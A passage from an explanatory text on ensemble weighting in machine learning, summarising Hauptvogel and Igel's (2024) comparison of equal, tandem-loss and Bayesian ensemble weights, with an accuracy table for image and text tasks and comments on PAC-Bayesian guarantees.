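Here π is a set of weights fixed in advance, usually equal, and λ is any number between 0 and 2. The KL term penalises weights that move far from π, and the penalty shrinks as m grows. The limit holds for all weights and all values of λ at once, so it still holds for the weights and λ an analyst chooses by minimising it. The method requires held-out cases that were not used to train the members and that come from the same source as future cases.

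Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, compared these weights with equal ones and with Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network draws many versions of one network from the posterior on its internal parameters and averages their predictions. The tests covered film reviews, two collections of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and retinal scans. The equally weighted ensembles came from training the same network repeatedly from different random starts. The figures are accuracies in percent:

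| Task and network | Single network | Equal weights | Tandem-loss weights | Bayesian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.3 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.5 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79.8 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Retinal scans | 89.5 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 |

Every ensemble was better than a single network, but the choice of weights made almost no difference. This is expected when the members come from the same training recipe, because none of them has a lasting advantage and the best weights are therefore equal. Hauptvogel and Igel took the Bayesian results from earlier papers, which used different training set-ups and usually smaller ensembles. The comparison therefore shows that simple ensembles can match Bayesian ones, but a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

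Tandem-loss weights were more useful when the members differed in quality. Hauptvogel and Igel added versions of each network saved part-way through training, which are less accurate and closely related to the final version. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, weighting all the saved versions equally lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.0%, while tandem-loss weights gave 79.3%. On film reviews, in a set-up where the final versions did badly, adding the earlier ones with tandem-loss weights raised accuracy from 74.1% to 87.4%.

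Optimising the weights also raised the guaranteed accuracy of the vote. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 42.5% with equal weights to 74.3%, still far below the measured 93.8%. Optimising the weights requires labelled data, however. Hauptvogel and Igel fitted the weights on half of the test set, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so the tandem-loss ensembles used labelled cases that the equally weighted ones did not. When they instead held data back from training by giving each network a random resample, accuracy fell.
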